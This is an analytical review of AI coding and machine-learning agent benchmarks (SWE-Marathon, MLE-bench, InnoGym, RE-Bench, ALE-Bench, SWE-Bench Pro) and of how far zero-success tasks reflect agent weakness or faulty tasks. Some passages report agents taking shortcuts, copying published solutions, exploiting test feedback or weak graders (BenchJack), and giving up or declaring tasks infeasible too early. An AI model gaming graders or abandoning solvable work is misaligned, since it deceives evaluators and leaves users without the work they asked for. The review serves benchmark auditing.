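The tasks in SWE-Marathon are larger, and each is expected to take a person 40 to 400 hours. They include rewriting Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many computers, and building a spreadsheet program. Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold with five runs per task, or 1,300 runs in total. No combination solved more than 30%.

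They collected 746 failed runs on ten of the tasks. They excluded 141 in which the software crashed before the agent did anything and 79 with too little evidence, which left 526:

| Main label | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted program did not work | 219 | 41.6% |
| Time ran out | 165 | 31.4% |
| Attempted shortcut | 81 | 15.4% |
| Agent stopped too early | 40 | 7.6% |
| Agent's own tests missed the error | 21 | 4.0% |

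The agents had two to ten hours, depending on the task, but were not told the limit. They could not plan their time properly, which may explain some of the 165 timeouts. But telling an agent about the time does not always help, since automatic reminders lowered Malena's medal rate in the scaffold study.

The abstract of *SWE-Marathon* also lists declaring a task infeasible as a common failure, but the classification doesn't count it separately. The closest label, stopping too early, includes agents that refused after a brief look at the task, so some of the 40 runs with that label, but not all, may be cases of this failure.

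The same label covers very different runs. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 built a C compiler that passed 778 of 780 visible tests. It had identified the two failures but submitted anyway, and the run scored zero.

Longer runs did not do better on SWE-Marathon. Within each task, the fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the fifth that used the most. Some long runs were very repetitive. In one, the agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Persistence seems to help when an agent is learning from its measurements, but not when it is stuck.

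Competitions provide less evidence about time. On GTOC 12, the agent often tried searches that were too large for the available time or memory instead of simplifying the problem. On the Kaggle tasks, Au and colleagues argue that AIDE ends its search without properly tuning hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model trains. Instructions to tune them raised the average score on seven of the nine tasks, by as much as 0.388.

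That largest gain probably has little to do with tuning. Four of the ten ordinary runs on the task had no valid submission, and the other six averaged 0.969. Counting the four failures as zero lowers the average to 0.581, a drop of 0.388, which equals the gain. The second-largest gain, 0.218, similarly matches the effect of three missing submissions. On these two tasks, the new instructions seem to have helped the agent make a valid submission.

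Another change was to have AIDE favour programs that had led to good results when choosing which to develop next, while still sometimes trying uncertain ones. With 20 first drafts per run in both conditions, this reduced the number of runs without a result from 33 to 15 out of 90. Ordinary AIDE had 17 such runs in the experiment on repeated bugs, so the improvement over it may be small.

### Weak validation

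An agent can test its work carefully and still miss an error if its tests leave out cases that matter. In one SWE-Marathon run, Claude Opus 4.7 worked on an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers. The agent's own tests reported 34,212 passes and no failures, but they didn't catch that the interpreter failed to reject faulty programs, which the official tests also checked.

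In a prediction contest, weak validation usually leads to a poor submission, not a missing one, as with Best-of-N in the scaffold study.

*TraceML* gives some evidence of what good validation looks like among human competitors. Many of them used K-fold validation, which splits the training data into several parts and tests on each in turn. Across the seven competitions, people who averaged predictions across these parts tended to finish higher (a rank correlation of 0.59), while those who relied on a single held-out part tended to finish lower (0.50). People who use better validation may also have more experience or spend more time, so the correlations don't show how much the technique itself helped.

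Codex, one of the two agents in *TraceML*, used K-fold averaging at least as often as people did, so a lack of it does not explain the agents' results. Codex differed more from people in how it dealt with errors. Edits that explicitly fixed an error made up 11.1% of people's changes and 1.5% of Codex's.

### Lack of a good method

Since no GTOC 12 attempt earned a score, del Campo and colleagues judged the plans separately from the code. Nine models each wrote 100 plans, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked every plan against 26 yes-or-no criteria written by specialists at the University of Auckland. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 9.3 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 17.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 21.2.

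Faulty code explains the zero scores, because even a simple plan could have produced a valid mission if the code had worked. But the study's conclusion that the models' limitation is "entirely in the implementation" makes the plans sound better than they were. On the criteria for coordinating the fleet, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned only 34% of the points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 59%. Gaps in the plans would probably have limited the score of a working program.

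The plan scores also depend on the judge. In a check on ten plans written by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 19.6 points and GPT-5 gave 13.2. The debugging logs come only from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it's unclear from them whether Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best planner, would have written better code.

A method also has to suit the data. To test whether agents use what they learn about a dataset, Au and colleagues put a deliberately false analysis into the agents' prompts, and scores hardly changed. AIDE mentioned the analysis in 21% of cases, and the analysis affected its choice of input features in 5%. The test is not entirely fair, since ignoring a false analysis is sensible and AIDE's prompts tell its backbone model not to explore the data.

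*TraceML* compares how agents and people develop a solution. The agents are Codex and MLEvolve, both running on GPT-5.4-mini for 12 hours. The human record consists of saved versions of public Kaggle notebooks, often from several weeks of work, so it leaves out anything people did privately.

The study counts an edit as a change of direction if it alters the type of model, the representation of the data, the training objective or the validation scheme. Such changes made up 25% of people's edits, 9% of Codex's and 58% of MLEvolve's. People's scores tended to improve in the three steps after a change of direction, while MLEvolve's gains and losses cancelled out.

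The best human entrants also returned to ideas they had set aside. They did so in 9% of the versions where it was possible, and 78% of these returns led to a better score than the earlier version. Codex returned once in 658 opportunities and MLEvolve never in 344. When Codex combined several models, it mostly adjusted the weight given to each, whereas the best entrants more often added a new model.

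These comparisons rest on few agent runs. One Codex run supplied 1,017 of the 1,695 edits, while four others had fewer than ten each. The MLEvolve figures come from three runs.

The researchers turned the human habits into a planning prompt of about a thousand tokens. In it, they told Codex to start with a small working program, use K-fold validation, combine models early and avoid repeating one kind of change. They also sent a reminder every 30 minutes. For comparison, they sent other runs reminders without the planning advice.

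| Competition | Better score is | Standard prompt | Planning prompt | Reminders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of texts | lower | 0.510 | 0.505 and 0.517 | 0.512 |
| Survival after a transplant | higher | 0.675 | 0.670 and 0.680 | 0.670 |
| Quality of questions and answers | higher | 0.371 | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Essay grading | higher | 0.771 | 0.817 and 0.808 | 0.796 |
| Harmful brain activity | lower | 1.050 | 0.718 | 1.377 |
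| Catheters on chest X-rays | higher | 0.545 | 0.877 | 0.583 |
| Credit default | higher | 0.023 | 0.781 | 0.022 |

Scores improved on five of the seven tasks and stayed within the noise, about 0.01, on the other two. *TraceML* reports that reminders without the planning advice did no better than the standard prompt. The figures do show small gains from reminders alone on three tasks, but the planning advice added more on each of those.

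The two largest gains, on catheters and credit default, suggest that the standard runs had a more basic problem than a lack of expert habits. They scored 0.545 on catheters, where guessing gives 0.5, and close to zero on credit default. Both submissions were valid but almost worthless, much like InnoGym's results on cell images. A misleading validation score probably doesn't explain this, because Codex could grade its work as often as it liked. On credit default, it saved only six versions of its program in 12 hours. The advice to begin with a small working program may have helped most here, although each score comes from a single run.

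## Agents and people given the same time

Most comparisons between agents and competition entrants give people far more time, as *TraceML* did, and time is only one of their advantages.

### Why a leaderboard is an uneven comparison

The best human result is the highest of many, so it would lie well above a typical result even if every team were equally skilled. Suppose 1,000 equally skilled teams enter a contest, and luck alone spreads their scores in a bell curve with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 2. Half the time, the winning score would be above 86.4, which is 3.2 standard deviations above the average. The winning score is below 86.4 only if all 1,000 scores are, and for that to happen half the time, each team must have a probability of 0.5^(1/1000), or 0.9993, of scoring below it.

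An agent with exactly the same skill as these teams then makes one run. It beats the average half the time and reaches the top 10%, the bronze cutoff in a contest of this size, about one time in ten. But it beats the winner only one time in 1,001, because each of the 1,001 entries is equally likely to be the best. If the agent makes *k* runs against *N* teams and its best run counts, its chance of a record is

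*k* / (*N* + *k*).

With nine runs, the number on each InnoGym task, the chance of a new record is 0.9% against 1,000 teams and 15% against 50. Teams on real leaderboards also differ in skill, which raises the top score further. InnoGym's lack of new records therefore doesn't show that its agents were worse than a typical entrant. The seven pairings of scaffold and task that scored below every known human entry are much better evidence of that.

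The organiser finds the best human entry by scoring every team on hidden data, whereas an agent usually has to choose among its own attempts without those scores. On OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues found that submitting the attempt with the best score on the visible cases kept about half of the gain from having eight attempts. Claude Fable 5.2's best runs averaged 13.7 points above its mean, so a user who chose this way might keep around seven of those points.

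Human entrants also learn from the public leaderboard after each submission, while InnoGym's agents could only check whether a submission was valid.

### RE-Bench: experts with eight hours

METR designed RE-Bench (2024) to compare agents and people over equal periods. METR wrote its seven research-engineering tasks, which include speeding up a program for a graphics processor and training a small language model to answer questions. *Buildrix* (2026) reports in an overview of agent benchmarks that METR gave 61 experts eight hours each. Some made more than one attempt, for a total of 71. Every attempt starts from working code, which scores 0, and METR's reference solution scores 1.

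Of the human experts' 71 attempts, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. Their solve rate would be only 24% if the reference solution were the pass mark. An agent's low solve rate is hard to interpret without a human figure like this, and InnoGym doesn't have one.

The best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32, so people evidently gained more from extra time. Both sides could split the total time into several attempts and count the best, so the 32-hour human score comes from separate eight-hour attempts.

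That advantage may not have lasted. Intology (2025), a start-up, reported in November that its system Locus, which does research by itself for several days, had outperformed human experts on RE-Bench with the same resources. METR's experts worked for only eight hours at a time, so a comparison over several days has to pool attempts by different people and can't show what one expert would achieve in a full week.

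*Singularity-Bench* (November 2026) compares agents with systems that people built, rather than with people working under a time limit. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code matched or beat the human-built systems on all six of the benchmark's AI-engineering tasks. It scored 1.25 overall, while the ten other agents averaged 0.60. Six of the 11 agents scored zero on the task about inference (running a trained model). Testing only those six might have suggested that the task was beyond current AI.

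### ALE-Bench: past contests with a timer

Programming contests allow a closer comparison, because agents can work on the same problem and get the same feedback as thousands of people. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) turns 40 past AtCoder Heuristic Contests into a benchmark. AtCoder, a Japanese company, holds 10 to 18 of these contests a year, each with about 1,000 entrants and one new optimisation problem that is too hard to solve optimally. In one contest, entrants wrote a program that chose from a long list of delivery requests and planned a short route, visiting each pickup point before its drop-off point. The program had two seconds for each list.

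A timer starts when the agent opens a problem. Until time runs out, the agent can run its program on test inputs, see the scores, create more inputs and look at pictures of the solution. It then submits a final version for scoring on hidden inputs. The agent's rank among the original contestants determines its "performance", a number usually between 0 and 3,500.

The short contests last about four hours, and the long ones last one to two weeks. Imajuku and colleagues gave agents four hours on both. The table shows average performance.

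| Entrant | Short contests | Long contests | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high, one answer | 866 | 808 | 841 |
| o4-mini-high, four hours | 1,677 | 1,307 | 1,520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one answer | 938 | 688 | 832 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, four hours | 1,389 | 1,301 | 1,352 |
| Human average | 1,252 | 1,257 | 1,260 |

Both models scored well below the human average when they gave a single answer, with corrections only if the code failed to run. They scored above it when they had four hours to work and received a score after each attempt. Because the second condition added both time and feedback, we can't tell how much each contributed.

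On the short contests, where o4-mini-high and people had roughly equal time, the model was 425 points above the human average. On the long contests, its lead was only 50 points, but it had four hours and people had at least 199. Imajuku and colleagues think the more sophisticated solutions people develop in long contests are harder for AI to match. The model's shorter time could explain the smaller lead just as well.

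Even with equal time, the comparison depends on how researchers combine results across contests. AtCoder's rating system placed o4-mini-high in the top 11.8% of people, while its average performance placed it in the top 22.3%. The rating rewards very good results and hardly penalises bad ones, which encourages people to take risks but also favours entrants with uneven results. The model reached a performance of 1,600 in 32.5% of contests, compared with 56.2% for people with similar ratings. It reached 2,400, an exceptional result, slightly more often than they did (5.0% against 4.0%).

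Copying probably doesn't explain the good results. Performance did not drop noticeably on contests held after the models' training data ended, and a contest organiser who read the 12 best programs found none that resembled a human entry closely enough to suggest plagiarism.

These are results from 2025. By November 2026, as Dong and colleagues found, beating the median contestant no longer separated the leading models.

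### Live contests in 2025 and 2026

Problems in a live contest are new, so neither agents nor people can have seen the solutions. The table lists seven contests with an AI entrant. The results for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, come from a system that ran under contest conditions.

| Date | Contest | Time | AI entrant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
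| May 2025 | AtCoder Heuristic Contest 47 | about 4 hours | ALE-Agent | 21st, among more than 1,000 people |
| Summer 2025 | AtCoder world final, heuristic | 10 hours | OpenAI model | 2nd, against 12 people |
| Dec 2025 | AtCoder Heuristic Contest 58 | 4 hours | ALE-Agent | 1st, against 804 people |
| July 2026 | AtCoder world final, heuristic | 2 days | OpenAI agent | 1st |
| July 2026 | AtCoder world final, algorithm | 7 hours | OpenAI system | 1st, against 12 people |
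| Aug 2026 | IOI | same as contestants | Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | above the best human score |
| Autumn 2026 | ISUCON | 8 hours | Claude Code with a custom scaffold | 1st |

ALE-Agent was developed by Sakana AI, the Japanese company that built ALE-Bench with AtCoder. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* describes the agent's 21st-place finish in May 2025. Seven months later, the agent won a contest for the first time. It made its first submission in that contest after two hours and immediately took first place in the provisional ranking.

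Despite this win, the agent isn't as good as the best contestants. Sakana AI calculated that the agent's rating across all its contests corresponds to 66th place among active users, and ratings tend to overstate the ability of AI entrants. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the December problem, had expected it to be hard for language models. After reading the logs, Nochide thought people still reasoned more accurately about one part of the problem, but that the agent had gained more from trying a huge number of variations.

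The two world finals show how quickly the balance between agents and people changed in longer contests. In 2025 OpenAI's model led for most of the ten hours before Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it. He won by about 9.5%, according to GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*. This resembles the 2024 RE-Bench results, in which agents started fast but people gained more from the remaining time.

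A year later the organisers chose a heuristic problem meant to favour people, and OpenAI's agent still won easily. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) quotes Psyho's guess that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) says that contestants had one problem, had to wait at least five minutes between submissions, and were ranked at the end on inputs that the provisional ranking had not used. AtCoder accepted no submissions between 22:00 and 08:00. If the agent could keep working through the night, it had more usable time than the finalists, who needed sleep.

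The algorithm final, which asks for exact solutions, had no such break. OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best person, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). There were two problems that no person solved. The system failed repeatedly on the two hardest problems during the first two hours, then solved one after about three hours and the other later. It had usually finished everything in earlier contests within an hour, so this result shows that it could also make progress on problems it had failed at first.

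At the IOI, OpenAI's system narrowly missed a bronze medal in 2024, and a year later only five of the 330 contestants ranked above it. In 2026, a different system, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, scored 535.4 out of 600 points, compared with 498.27 for the best contestant and 361.12 for the gold cutoff, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026). The system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants.

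### Equal time does not mean equal resources

Entrants given the same time can do different amounts of work. In ALE-Bench's four-hour sessions, o4-mini-high wrote more than 100 programs, and ALE-Agent wrote about 1,000. For its December win, ALE-Agent called two language models 4,773 times, and the four-hour run cost about $1,300.

More attempts can raise the score substantially. On the 2025 IOI problems, a smaller Nemotron model scored 291 points after training, and 468 when a program repeatedly had it write, test and refine different solutions. The gold cutoff was 438.3. On ten of ALE-Bench's problems, Imajuku and colleagues raised ALE-Agent's average from 1,264 to 1,879 by making it search more widely, but the cost per problem rose from $11 to $100.

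The time limit also excludes preparation. ISUCON is a Japanese contest in which teams have eight hours to make a slow web service as fast as possible. In 2026 an agent running on Claude Code took first place after working all eight hours without human help. But its developer had spent more than three months building and testing the scaffold, partly on past ISUCON problems. In *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい*, the blogger laiso (2026) considers this preparation more important than the unattended run. Human contestants also practise for years, so it's unclear what equal preparation would mean.

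The ISUCON organisers placed no limits on AI, so the contest compared an unattended agent with agents that people supervised, not with people working alone. In *ISUCON2026 準優勝 参加記*, the runner-up, ichyo (2026), describes giving Claude Code a prepared prompt, watching it work and occasionally asking a question, which sometimes led to an improvement. The organisers had also made the problem larger with AI in mind. In *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, whywaita (2026) explains that in earlier years they had left out elements that teams were unlikely to get through in eight hours.

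Direct comparisons may become rarer. AtCoder's *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* (2026) proposed separate divisions in its long contests for people who use AI and people who don't, and a ban on generative AI in its short contests, except for minor uses such as code completion. Even the division with AI would exclude agents built for these contests, such as ALE-Agent. AtCoder worries that results will otherwise depend on how much contestants can spend.

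### What these contests leave untested

Near-zero solve rates cannot be explained by saying that agents always fall behind people after a few hours, because OpenAI's agent won a two-day contest final. The contests also show that an agent can keep improving a program for many hours when it can measure the effect of each change.

The live results in the table don't show how agents compare with people on work that takes weeks, because none comes from a contest longer than two days. People have up to 15 days in the long AtCoder contests, but ALE-Bench gave its agents four hours on those problems. After its December 2025 win, Sakana AI still listed tasks lasting several days or more as a future goal.

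AtCoder's problems also avoid much of what went wrong on InnoGym. They come with a precise statement, a scoring program and a way to generate test inputs, and solutions normally run for only two to ten seconds on an ordinary processor. Entrants don't have to work out an unfamiliar dataset, install specialised software or train a large model. RE-Bench is closer to machine-learning research, but it provides working starting code, which removes the step at which InnoGym's agents may have failed.

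ISUCON comes closer to those practical difficulties. Entrants receive a working but slow service spread over several servers, and a speed-up counts only if the service still behaves correctly. When the runner-up's agent rewrote the whole program, the first test run failed because users could see posts that should have been hidden. The agent had a passing version 23 minutes later.

The most useful comparison for the two InnoGym tasks where no agent made a valid submission would be to give machine-learning engineers the same files, hardware and 12 hours. If most of them also failed, the zeros would be due more to the test conditions than to a weakness specific to AI agents.

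## Checks on whether the unsolved tasks can be solved

An agent can fail a task because the task is broken. InnoGym's two tasks without a valid submission are evidence about agents only if the tasks are valid, which means two things here:

- A competent solver could complete the task under the agent's own conditions, with the same instructions, files, hardware and time.
- The score reflects the work that the task asks for.

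*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar standard for software tasks, where a solution must pass if and only if it follows the instructions. Auditors can't try every possible solution, so they look for exceptions, such as a correct solution that fails or a wrong one that passes.

### What a task with no successes can measure

A task that no agent solves can't rank them, because they all get the same score on it, and it shrinks the differences between their averages. With failures counted as −1, MLAB's average ratio on InnoGym's ten tasks is −0.62 and AIDE's is −0.82. Without the two tasks on which every run failed, the averages are −0.52 and −0.77, so MLAB's lead grows from 0.20 to 0.25.

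An unsolved task can still be useful for measuring the progress of later agents if researchers know that someone can solve it. The 53 MLE-bench competitions on which MLAB won no medals in 2024 became useful in this way because people had already reached the medal cutoffs. If a task is impossible, the first agent to pass it has probably found a flaw in the grader.

Some researchers avoid the problem by dropping tasks that no agent solves. For their experiments with several agents, Brilliantov and colleagues kept only tasks that Kimi K3 could solve. This removes impossible tasks, but also every solvable task that is still too hard for the agents.

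Impossible tasks make up a growing share of failures as agents improve. Suppose a benchmark has 100 solvable tasks and five impossible ones. An agent that solves 20 tasks fails 85, and about 6% of those are impossible. An agent that solves 95 fails ten, and half of those are impossible. The tasks most worth checking are therefore those that no strong agent has solved.

### Known faults in MLE-bench

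Chan and colleagues publish a list of known problems in MLE-bench. In April 2026 it covered 11 of the 75 competitions.

| Problem | Competitions | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly prepared data or files | spoken commands; neutrino directions; catheters on chest X-rays | unclear |
| Missing data | interactions between atoms in molecules | too low |
| Leaked test answers | gestures on video; smartphone positions; kidney tissue; requests for free pizza | too high |
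| Crowded leaderboard | two contests on artificial tabular data; one on toxic comments | tiny differences decide medals |

The test set for spoken commands has faults that push scores in opposite directions. It contains many more kinds of label than it should, which makes the task harder, but it also includes speakers who appear in the training data, which makes the task easier.

The molecule task is the clearest candidate for a zero solve rate caused by the benchmark itself. A program has to predict how strongly pairs of atoms interact, which depends on where the atoms are. Kaggle gave its entrants the atoms' positions for every molecule, but MLE-bench's preparation script left them out for the test molecules, so agents had less information than the human entrants.

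ScienceFlow won no medal on this task in three runs. Brilliantov and colleagues restored the missing positions, and Kimi K3 could solve the repaired task. The agents differ too, so this doesn't prove that the missing data caused ScienceFlow's failure.

Brilliantov and colleagues also repaired three of the four tasks with leaked answers: gestures, smartphone positions and kidney tissue. In all four repairs, they changed only the files that agents receive and left the test items and hidden answers unchanged. Chan and colleagues recommend dropping the other leaky task, on pizza requests.

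An average can hide such faults because they partly cancel out. Malena won medals in 59.4% of runs on 29 original tasks and in 62.5% on 30 tasks that included the four repaired ones. The 30 tasks also included one new competition, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the repairs. But the small change in the average is consistent with restored data raising some scores and the removal of leaks lowering others.

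Known faults explain few of the competitions on which agents still win no medal. Of the 21 on which ScienceFlow won none, five are on the list of known problems:

- Claude Code has won a medal on neutrino directions, so that task is not impossible.
- The leak in the smartphone task should have made a medal easier to win.
- On the tabular task, the leaderboard is crowded, but the data are sound as far as anyone has reported.
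- The molecule task lacked data.
- The sample submission for the catheter task lacks some columns, which could mislead an agent about the required format.

Only the molecule and catheter tasks are plausible false zeros, but the list may be incomplete because it includes only problems that people noticed and reported.

Chan and colleagues have postponed the repairs because changing the tasks would invalidate existing leaderboard results. They plan to release the fixes together as a second version, with a leaderboard column showing which version each agent attempted. Until then, new entries must include the faulty tasks.

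### An audit of 731 software tasks

Dan and colleagues carried out a more systematic audit, though of software tasks rather than competitions. In SWE-Bench Pro, an agent must change a real program as instructed, and hidden tests then check the result. The public version had 731 tasks.

The main audit combined AI agents with human engineers:

1. A language model compared each instruction with the hidden tests and the reference solution, and a person reviewed its findings.
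2. Four agents attempted every task. A language model read each failed run and judged whether the agent or the task was at fault.
3. These two steps raised doubts about 200 tasks. In 404 hours of work, 23 engineers checked every one.
4. If an instruction left out something that the tests required, the engineers added it. They never changed a test to fit an instruction.
5. A different engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the corrected instruction alone. The repair counted only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

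The audit and the rounds of review before and after it led Dan and colleagues to repair 391 of the 731 tasks and discard another 89, which together make up 66% of the tasks.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading program or software environment | 228 | 19 | correct solutions fail |
| Tests require something the instruction omits | 119 | 22 | correct solutions fail |
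| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | correct solutions fail |
| Instruction gives away part of the answer | 18 | 4 | the task is too easy |
| Tests too weak | 1 | 33 | incomplete solutions pass |
| Other | 15 | 6 | – |

Of the 480 tasks, 403 (84%) had faults that can make a correct solution fail, and 56 (12%) had faults that can let an incorrect solution pass. The 403 tasks were not necessarily impossible, because many repairs to the grading programs only stopped them from running unrelated tests, which had sometimes caused crashes or timeouts. Dan and colleagues also cite an OpenAI audit, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

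Some of the faults caused zero solve rates on tasks that agents could otherwise solve. In one task, the agent had to write code that lists the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but agents that followed the instruction reported "Sample.app", and every agent failed. After the instruction was changed to require removing ".app", all five systems that tried the task succeeded.

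Dan and colleagues report on 27 repaired instructions in this way. Every earlier agent had failed the same 18 tasks. After the repairs, every leading agent solved the same 15, so at least six of those 15 were tasks that no earlier agent had solved.

False successes were common too. Before Dan and colleagues cut off internet access, a leading model copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the site that hosts the solutions, only 237 of those successes remained.

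On all 642 tasks in the repaired version, the reference solution passes and an empty submission fails. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks, and each task is solved by at least one leading agent. An agent's failure on this version is therefore much better evidence of a weakness in the agent than a failure on the original version.

The most common faults in SWE-Bench Pro are less likely on a Kaggle task, where a valid submission is a table of predictions. These faults could easily occur in InnoGym's code tasks, which require a function with exact inputs and outputs. If the description left out one detail of that function, every agent could fail for the same reason.

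### What remains when ten submissions count together

Another audit of software tasks, *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, July 2026), covers three benchmarks in which an agent has to make a program faster without changing its results. Each of the 740 tasks has a reference solution taken from a real improvement to the program.

The first check was to run each reference solution three times on each of four types of cloud computer. All but six of the 740 ran properly. The next table shows how many were faster than the original program in all 12 runs, and how many met the benchmark's rule for including a task, which usually requires a larger or clearer speedup.

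| Benchmark | Tasks | Always faster than the original | Always met the benchmark's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

On SWE-Perf, the median reference solution reduced the running time by only 0.03%, so ordinary variation between runs could determine whether it looked faster or slower. A reference solution that works on its author's computer is therefore weak evidence that an agent could match its result on another.

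Chen and colleagues then took the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks with stable reference solutions and looked at ten public submissions, each from an agent with a different backbone. For each task they asked whether at least one of the ten had reached a given mark:

| Pass mark | Tasks on which at least one submission passed | Tasks on which none did |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 450 | 0 |
| Faster than the original program | 449 | 1 |
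| At least as fast as the reference solution | 384 | 66 |

On most of the 66 remaining tasks, the best submission came close to the reference solution's speedup. The median best submission achieved about 85% of that speedup on GSO and 88% on SWE-fficiency. In 32 of the 66 cases, the best submission used the same general kind of improvement as the reference solution, so choosing the wrong approach doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

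At least one of the ten submissions matched the reference solution on 30 of the 39 stable GSO tasks (77%). This is a generous measure, since the best single submission did so on only 41% of all GSO tasks. The two figures cover different sets of tasks, but part of the gap arises because different agents solve different tasks.

The failures on InnoGym's two tasks are more basic than those on the 66 speed tasks, each of which had at least one correct solution. InnoGym's zeros also come from one backbone rather than ten.

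### High scores without the work

Weak graders can give high scores even when the tasks haven't been solved. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, an AI system that searches a benchmark for ways to score well without doing the tasks. They ran it on ten popular benchmarks, including MLE-bench. It found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks.

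After one round of fixes to the benchmarks, almost all the original tricks stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones. The share of tasks open to cheating fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, where Wang and colleagues got it below 10% within three rounds. The others had deeper problems that small fixes couldn't remove, such as running the agent and the grader in the same environment.

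BenchJack's scores show what a system can do when it is designed to find flaws, so they don't measure how often ordinary agents cheat. They also can't explain near-zero solve rates.

The MLE-bench leaderboard has had a related dispute over agents that see their test scores during a run. Such an agent can try many variations and keep the one that happens to score best on the hidden answers, which human entrants couldn't do.

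Since April 2025, the leaderboard has marked entries whose developers say their agents used leaked test labels. In 2026 its maintainers moved two entries to a separate list because their agents had used feedback from the test set. A participant in the public discussion objected that other agents had used such feedback without declaring it, and that the policy punished developers for being open. Outsiders can't easily check whether other agents did this, because Chan and colleagues list no public source code for 12 of the 26 entries dated up to mid-February 2026.

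If the objection is right, some of the medal rates from 2025 and early 2026 are too high. But the overall rise doesn't depend on them. Brilliantov and colleagues never showed their agents any test scores, and Malena still won medals in most of its runs with GLM 5.2.

### A test for a task that no agent has solved

These audits suggest five checks for a zero-success task.

1. Run a reference solution under the agent's conditions, with only the files the agent receives, on the same hardware and within the same time limit. If it fails, those conditions may be enough to explain the zero. On MLE-bench's original molecule task, for example, a winning human program that used the atoms' positions would fail for lack of data.
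2. Submit a trivial answer in the correct form, such as the same guess for every item. The validator should accept it and the grader should give it a low score. If the validator rejects it, the fault may lie in the validator or in the description of the format.
3. Read the validator's error messages from the failed runs. The same error in every run suggests a shared obstacle, such as a missing library or a misleading instruction. Many different errors suggest ordinary bugs, and no errors at all suggest that the agents never submitted anything.
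4. Give agents working code to start from. If they now make valid submissions, the obstacle was probably building the first version.
5. Raise the time limit and the number of runs. This check comes last because it costs the most, and because a broken task will fail every additional run too.

A task can pass the first check even if its instructions leave out something essential. In SWE-Bench Pro, the hidden tests and the reference solution come from the same change to the program, so the solution can meet requirements that the instructions never mention. Such an omission would show up only when a solver works from the instructions alone.

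### The two InnoGym tasks under this test

The table shows how far each check has gone for Cross-Domain Meta-Learning and Temporal Action Localisation.

| Check | Status |
|---|---|
| Reference solution | Ran in InnoGym's environment; running time not reported |
| Trivial answer | Tried on tasks that require an answer file; no such test reported for code tasks |
| Validator's errors | No published analysis |
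| Starting code | Only in MLRC-Bench, a separate benchmark with its own version of both tasks |
| More time and runs | Not tried on these two tasks |

Zhang and colleagues did much of the work for the first check when they reproduced the known solutions to both tasks in InnoGym's environment.

The paper doesn't report whether any of these solutions finished within the agents' 12 hours, ran on the same hardware, or used only the files that agents could see. The two tasks can be solved in InnoGym's environment, but nobody has shown that they can be solved under the agents' conditions.

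Agents in MLRC-Bench made valid submissions to both competitions within five hours. If InnoGym's versions are similar, 12 hours is enough for a valid submission, though perhaps not for a competitive one.

Zhang and colleagues tried trivial submissions only on tasks that don't require code. If InnoGym's meta-learning task requires code, as MLRC-Bench's version does, someone should try a very simple program on it, such as one that always predicts the first image category. For action localisation, a suitable trivial answer might be the same action at the same moment in every video.

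Reading the error messages would take the least work of the missing checks, because the 18 failed runs already exist. If most of the runs ended with the same error, the next step would be to compare that error with the task description.

More runs with DeepSeek-v3.1 would probably tell us less than a few runs with a stronger backbone.

The evidence so far suggests that both tasks are solvable and that the agents failed to build a first program of the required form. An incomplete task description could also explain the zeros. The reference solutions were written using the original contest's instructions, but Zhang and colleagues rewrote the task descriptions for InnoGym. The reference solutions could therefore run correctly even if the new descriptions lacked a detail that agents needed.

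The blind check that Dan and colleagues used would detect such a gap if the engineer had never seen the contest or its solutions. The engineer would need to make only one valid submission, of any quality.
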